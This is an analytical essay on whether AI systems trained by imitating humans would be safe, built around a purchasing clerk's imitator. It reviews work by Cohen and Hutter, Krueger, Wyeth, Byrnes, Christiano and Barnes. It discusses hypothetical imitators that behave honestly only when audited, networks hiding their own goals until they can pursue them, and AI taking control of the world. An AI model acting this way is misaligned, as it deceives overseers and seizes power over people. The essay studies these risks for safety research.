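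The employer would still have to compare the first imitator's pattern with the clerk's. The employer would also have to disguise the tests, because an imitator that is strict only when a request looks like a test would get the same results every month too.

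## The argument that an AI imitating humans would be safe

The worst that the clerk's imitator could do with the unaudited budget is ruin a company. Some researchers fear that much more capable AI systems could take control of the world and cause human extinction. If imitating people gave such a system human character, the danger might be small, because hardly anyone wants humanity to die out. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue roughly as follows:

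1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who gained it would then accept human extinction.
3. An imitator that took control and caused or allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human.
4. An advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well.
5. So an advanced imitator will probably not cause extinction in this way.

Nobody has ever had the means to control humanity, so the fact that nobody has done it doesn't show how many people would if they could. The argument is also only about extinction, so it doesn't rule out an imitator that governs the world as a dictator, or one that does smaller harms such as emptying the clerk's budget.

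The argument depends mostly on the claim that an advanced imitator imitates well. Developers can check this only in situations that people have faced, and nobody has faced a real chance to control humanity. Cohen and Hutter point out that an imitator that took control would be easy to tell from a human, but by then it would be too late to retrain it. The imitation therefore has to stay accurate where there is no human example to compare it with. Copying a trait level or an if-then profile can't ensure that, so the argument needs the imitator to copy the psychological basis of character. It needs only the part that nearly everyone shares, such as caring whether other people live, and an imitator could have that even if it got everything peculiar to the clerk wrong.

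An imitator that fails in an unfamiliar situation isn't necessarily dangerous. A vast number of policies fit any record of behavior, but in a new situation nearly all of them would take actions that achieve nothing. Taking over the world would require a long series of well-chosen actions. To make a convincing objection, a critic therefore has to explain why training would produce an imitator that stops acting like a person but remains competent.

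An imitator might also be safe because its abilities are limited. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) finds no reason to expect pure imitation to produce abilities beyond those of the people imitated. The paper's alternative is a model that predicts what people would write under specified conditions, including people who don't exist yet. Such a model could produce work beyond the abilities of anyone in the training data, but still within those of some conceivable human. Even an imitator with ordinary human abilities could become powerful if its owner ran thousands of copies at many times human speed, and then its character would matter a great deal.

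### A planner without human limits

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, suggests how an imitator could be competent but unlike a person. People plan, so a flexible network that imitates their decisions should learn something close to human planning, but probably not an exact copy. For example, a person might plan only a limited time ahead, while the network learns to plan without that limit. The network would then have more reason to gather money and power, because they help with almost any long-term goal.

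Suppose the clerk could take over approvals for three other departments, which would take 100 hours to arrange and then save 5 hours a month. A clerk who looks 12 months ahead expects to save only 60 hours and doesn't take them over. A planner with no time limit sees that the savings will make up the 100 hours after 20 months and goes ahead. If every option in the archive had made up its setup time within three months, both would have made the same choices, and no one could use the archive to tell them apart.

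Cohen and Hutter restate the worry in terms of simplicity. A network that favors simple explanations might learn "accomplish X optimally" instead of "accomplish X as a human would", because the first is often the simpler idea. They reply that the network has to explain all of its data. If people looked optimal in only a few contexts, the network would need an awkward rule that people plan perfectly in those contexts and like humans everywhere else. They also argue that a perfect planner would first take control of the world to secure its goal, and that no human action looks like part of such a plan, not even spending hours on the wording of a paper.

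This is a strong reply to the extreme version of the objection, because every lunch break in the archive is evidence against a clerk who would do anything to save the company money. The reply is weaker against a planner that is somewhat too patient, like the one that takes over three departments, because only a few of the clerk's choices would be evidence against it. Such a planner would be an overambitious clerk rather than a conqueror, unless it had far greater powers than a clerk.

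A network improves gradually, and it might learn that people plan before it learns how lazily they do it. Developers who used it at that stage would have a planner without the human limits. Krueger was unsure how serious this problem was, and noted that mistakes in imitation might be fairly harmless and that developers might choose networks that can't learn to plan.

### A story about a dangerous AI

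Human writing also contains competent characters who want to destroy humanity. Cohen and Hutter take an objection about such characters from a 2022 short story by Gwern Branwen. In the story, a system trained to imitate human text concludes that its own recent actions are the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI, and it continues that story in the expected way, by taking over the world. Branwen considers this scenario plausible enough to discuss but not likely.

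Cohen and Hutter doubt that an imitator would make this mistake unless somebody wrote the opening of such a story for it, as the makers of a program called ChaosGPT did. People on Earth wrote the training text, and that explains the text better than the mistaken account does. Cohen and Hutter add that even partway through such a story, an imitator would write what a human author would write. Human authors can describe a character who takes over the world, but they don't know how to do it themselves, so connecting the character's words to the internet wouldn't make the plan work.

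The second point is convincing about world domination, but it doesn't apply to crimes that people know how to commit. Many writers could describe a workable way to steal from a company with no auditor. The first point is also weaker once the imitator is in use. An imitator that colleagues address as "the purchasing AI" is an AI with unusual powers, and the human writing most similar to its situation may well be fiction. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that Claude sometimes drew on such stories.

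Most of the other objections that Cohen and Hutter discuss involve a part of the network that has its own goals and imitates people only until it can pursue those goals. They reply that such a part would exist only because it helped predict human actions, so it would not need to understand its effects on the outside world. They also expect training to gradually remove it, though they admit that this depends on the network's design and is "not a knockdown argument".

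### Learning over years

Cole Wyeth proposes imitating a person so faithfully that it amounts to copying their mind. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, he imagines a computer running a scan of someone's brain at faster than normal speed. The copy would be more capable than the person and still share most of their goals. He expects a typical copy to care at least a little about its original, and to protect the original if the copy became very powerful. Since nobody can make such a scan, he would have a program learn the person gradually by imitation.

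Wyeth disagrees with Cohen and Hutter about large neural networks, which he suspects are not safe imitators by default. One reason is that predicting a person can be harder than simulating one. If a person makes 20 yes-or-no choices, one run of a simulation produces a possible result. But there are about a million possible results, so finding the probability of a particular one by counting could take millions of runs. A network that has to supply such probabilities might become smarter than the person, and might develop aims of its own.

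To fix this, Wyeth would make prediction easier by giving the network recordings of the person's brain activity. If those recordings nearly determined what the person would do next, a single simulation would be enough. But the network might then just read off a decision the brain had already made, so as training goes on, the recordings should come from longer before the action being predicted. Wyeth would also train the network from scratch, so that if the method failed, the result would probably not start out much smarter than the person.

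The main objection to the proposal is that an imitator captures a person at one moment, while people go on learning for years. For example, suppose an imitator trains on records of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, as it improved from beginner to a rating of 2500, which is grandmaster strength. To continue that improvement, the imitator would have to reach 3500 by itself, with its weights frozen. A player rated 2500 would score only about 0.3 percent against one rated 3500. AlphaZero would close this gap by playing millions more games and changing its weights after them, and the objection is that a frozen network can't imitate that process.

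Wyeth answers that a better imitator could learn to update itself the way the person or program it imitates does, if it had the same chess simulator and played about as many games. Critics reply that developers would in practice attach a separate learning method, which could change the imitator's goals. For example, a Pac-Man player that imitates people who are kind to the ghosts would soon stop being kind if it were then trained for a high score. Wyeth says he would keep imitation as the only objective, but over much longer periods.

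Steven Byrnes makes a similar objection in *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). He imagines taking a language model whose training data contained nothing about linear algebra, putting textbooks on the subject in its prompt, and asking it hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that it would fail, though nobody has run the experiment. The ideas build on each other, as eigenvectors do on matrices, and the model has to work through all of them again for every token it writes. A person would spend months on the books, and each chapter would change how they understood the next. In the discussion of his post, others reply that a model can write itself explanations that are easier for later steps to read than the textbook, and that reinforcement learning could make it good at this.

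Imitating a person's character has a drawback whether or not the imitator can learn. Mischel and Shoda expected personality to stay stable only without new learning. An imitator that can't learn would keep the character the clerk had in the archive, even after three years of handling construction contracts that would have made the real clerk wiser. If it learned as the clerk does, it might also become corrupt as the clerk would.

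### What a faithful copy would inherit

*3. Uploading* points out that copies of people wouldn't reliably serve other people's interests, because people don't. Even a perfect copy of the clerk would have the same local traits. It would also react to power as the clerk would, and nobody has observed how the clerk does.

A copy could face conditions that no person has experienced. If it ran 10,000 times faster than a brain, a day's wait for an email would feel like 27 years. Wyeth accepts that a copy running that fast might go insane, that torture could turn nearly any copy against its original, and that copies would drift from their originals over time. But he is confident that he would not exploit a copy of himself or, as a copy, scheme against the original. He may be right about himself, but he is relying on the same kind of evidence as the people who told Milgram they would stop at about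 150 volts.

How reassuring it is that "very few" humans would do something dangerous also depends on who is copied and how many times. Suppose one person in 1,000 would turn on everyone else if given enough power. If developers imitate 1,000 different people, the chance that they include at least one such person is 63 percent. If they run 1,000 copies of a single person, the chance is only 0.1 percent, but if that person is dangerous, all 1,000 copies will be too, and they will probably cooperate.

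Cohen and Hutter's best answer is to compare imitation with the main alternative, reinforcement learning. They argue that a sufficiently capable reinforcement learning system that plans over a long period would probably be far more dangerous than any imitator, because its training makes it as competent as possible instead of as human as possible. Even a corrupt clerk wants people around to enjoy the money with, but a system rewarded only for cutting the company's costs has no reason to value the staff.

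That comparison seems right, and psychologists' findings about inconsistent behavior don't undermine it. The seminarians who hurried past a man in a doorway, for example, weren't trying to harm him. The comparison is a reason to prefer imitators to unconstrained optimizers, but it is little help in deciding how much power to give an imitator. It also holds only if the imitator still resembles a person when it gets that power.

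### Imitators that ask for help

One way around the problem is to build an imitator that notices when it doesn't know what the person would do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe one that keeps many possible models of the person. Each model has a weight, which rises when the model predicts the person's choices better than the others do. The imitator takes a model seriously if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all the likelier ones. For each action $a$, after the history $h$, it uses the lowest probability that any of these models gives:

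$$\pi_{\text{imitator}}(a \mid h) = \min_{\pi' \in \text{top models}} \pi'(a \mid h)$$

When the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator hands the decision to the person.

Suppose a supplier offers a bribe that nobody else will ever see, and the imitator is considering two models of the clerk.

| | Refuse | Accept | Ask the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
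| Model 1: honest | 99.9% | 0.1% | |
| Model 2: honest only when audited | 70% | 30% | |
| Imitator | 70% | 0.1% | 29.9% |

The imitator almost never takes the bribe on its own. If both models start with equal weight and $\alpha$ is .01, the imitator would stop considering Model 2 once the clerk had personally refused 13 such bribes. At this rate of asking, reaching 13 refusals would take about 43 offers.

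A third model might describe a clerk who would steal only if the sum were worth losing the job. The clerk could refuse any number of small sums without ruling out this model. But if a very large sum were on offer, this model and the honest one would predict different behavior, and the imitator would ask the clerk. So the imitator asks in exactly the cases where the record leaves the clerk's behavior undetermined, provided that somebody included the right models. The clerk would also face a real offer, whereas DAgger often asks what the person would have done in a hypothetical one.

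Cohen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, such an imitator asks the person less and less often and its choices come to match theirs. They also prove that if an event would have been extremely unlikely with the person in charge, there is a limit on how likely the imitator can make it. Unlike most earlier theory, their proofs allow for a world that never restarts, where mistakes such as losing a client or emptying an account may be permanent.

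The proofs require that the true model of the person be among the candidates from the start, which the three researchers admit is often unrealistic. Developers must also set $\alpha$ well below the true model's starting weight without knowing that weight. In the bribery example, the starting weight is ½, so the probability that the true model never leaves the list is at least 1 − .01/.5, or 98 percent. The results about events also require the world to respond the same way whether the person or the imitator acts. That condition would fail if suppliers tried harder to trick the imitator than they did to trick the clerk.

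In a small test, a simulated travel agent recommended restaurants to three fussy clients, who would quit if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. The imitator began with 531,441 possible models of the agent. It asked for help an average of 487 times over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

The theorem doesn't explain that result. It puts an upper limit on the sum, over all steps, of the cubed probability of asking. If the models started with equal weights, the limit for this test is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, but the sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768 anyway. The method worked because the task was simple, and a clerk would be much harder to model.

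An imitator of this kind needs only the clerk's if-then profile for familiar requests, not its psychological basis, because the clerk handles the rest. But somebody has to be available to answer, which is hard if the imitator works at thousands of times human speed. And if the unfamiliar situation is a chance to control humanity, the imitator passes that chance to a person.

### Imitating only small steps

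Paul Christiano, who has proposed several ways of training advanced AI with human help, would keep the network away from unfamiliar situations by having it imitate people only on small tasks. The question of whether to sign a construction contract, for example, breaks down into smaller questions, such as whether the total matches the quote and whether the supplier has a license. If these questions become simple enough, the network might learn to answer each one almost exactly as a person would. Many copies of the network would then work together on the original question.

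This needs only a narrow part of the if-then profile, in situations where examples are plentiful. But a careful clerk might notice that a contract is suspicious as a whole even though each piece looks fine, and a team of imitators could miss that. Krueger's worry can also return, because the team as a whole plans, and developers would train one network to imitate the whole team to save time. Christiano's answer is to have an overseer, with help from AI, look inside that network during training for signs that it has learned something harmful.

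### Imitating how people would learn from data

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, which Beth Barnes based on work with Christiano, applies imitation to people's judgment of evidence. In its main example, a network has to identify dog breeds. Every husky in the labeled photos stands on snow, but some huskies in the new photos stand on grass. The network might learn that any photo with a white lower half shows a husky. People would find it much more plausible that "husky" refers to the fluffy, wolf-like dog.

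The method searches for the written instructions $z$ with the highest total score:

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \left[ \ln P_H(z) + \sum_i \ln P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z) \right]$$

The first term reflects how plausible people find the instructions, and the second reflects how probable they find each label $y_i$ for photo $x_i$ if the instructions are right. Networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgment, since people couldn't make enough of them. People then use the best-scoring instructions to label some of the new photos, and a final network trains on those labels. Because people do the generalizing, no network has to predict how they would treat a kind of photo they haven't judged.

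Barnes presents this as a research proposal with serious gaps. Instructions for recognizing dogs might fit in a few pages, but nobody knows how to write down everything a network could learn about protein folding in a form that people can use. People could instead use the network itself, with notes on what each part does, but somebody would then have to make sure that a part labeled "husky" doesn't detect snow instead.

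The imitator in this scheme needs only the part of the psychological basis that determines which explanations of the evidence are plausible. Most people share much of that part, so the scheme doesn't depend on any one person's character. But people's sense of what is plausible may be a poor predictor of character. "Reject improper requests" and "reject whatever the auditor would reject" fit the clerk's archive equally well, so the choice between them would depend on what people find plausible about clerks. The students who made predictions for Milgram also relied on what seemed plausible, and were badly wrong.

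### Today's language models

Cohen and Hutter's argument applies to systems that learn only by imitation, which describes a language model fairly well after pretraining. But companies then train the models they release with reinforcement learning, which the argument does not cover and which Cohen and Hutter consider more dangerous than imitation.

Developers usually try to keep some of the benefit of imitation by penalizing the model for straying from its pretrained version. Let $\pi_0$ be the pretrained policy, $r$ the reward for an action and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The policy that does best under both is

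$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

*RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this restraint is unreliable when the pretrained model is a good predictor that accounts for its own uncertainty. Suppose the real clerk would accept a certain bribe once in a billion times. A predictor that has never seen such an offer can't be that sure the clerk would refuse, so it might reasonably assign acceptance a probability of 1 percent. Suppose also that accepting earns a reward of 10, refusing earns 0, and $\beta$ is 1. Reinforcement learning that penalizes departures from the clerk's true policy would produce a system that accepts about once in 45,000 times, but if it penalized departures from the predictor instead, the system would accept more than 99 percent of the time.

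So the restraint is weakest in unfamiliar situations, where the predictor is least certain. The paper proposes tying the system to an imitator that asks for help, because such an imitator underestimates how likely a person is to take an action instead of overestimating it. It uses the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to the action. As long as one of those models confidently predicts that the clerk would refuse, uncertainty can't make the bribe look acceptable.

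A company that built the clerk's imitator by fine-tuning a released model would therefore be adding five years of emails to a system that had already learned to pursue rewards. Most digital twins are also built on such systems. To rely on Cohen and Hutter's argument, the company would have to start from a model that had only imitated people. Wyeth expects such imitators to be considerably less capable for the same computing power, so a company in a hurry would have little reason to choose one.
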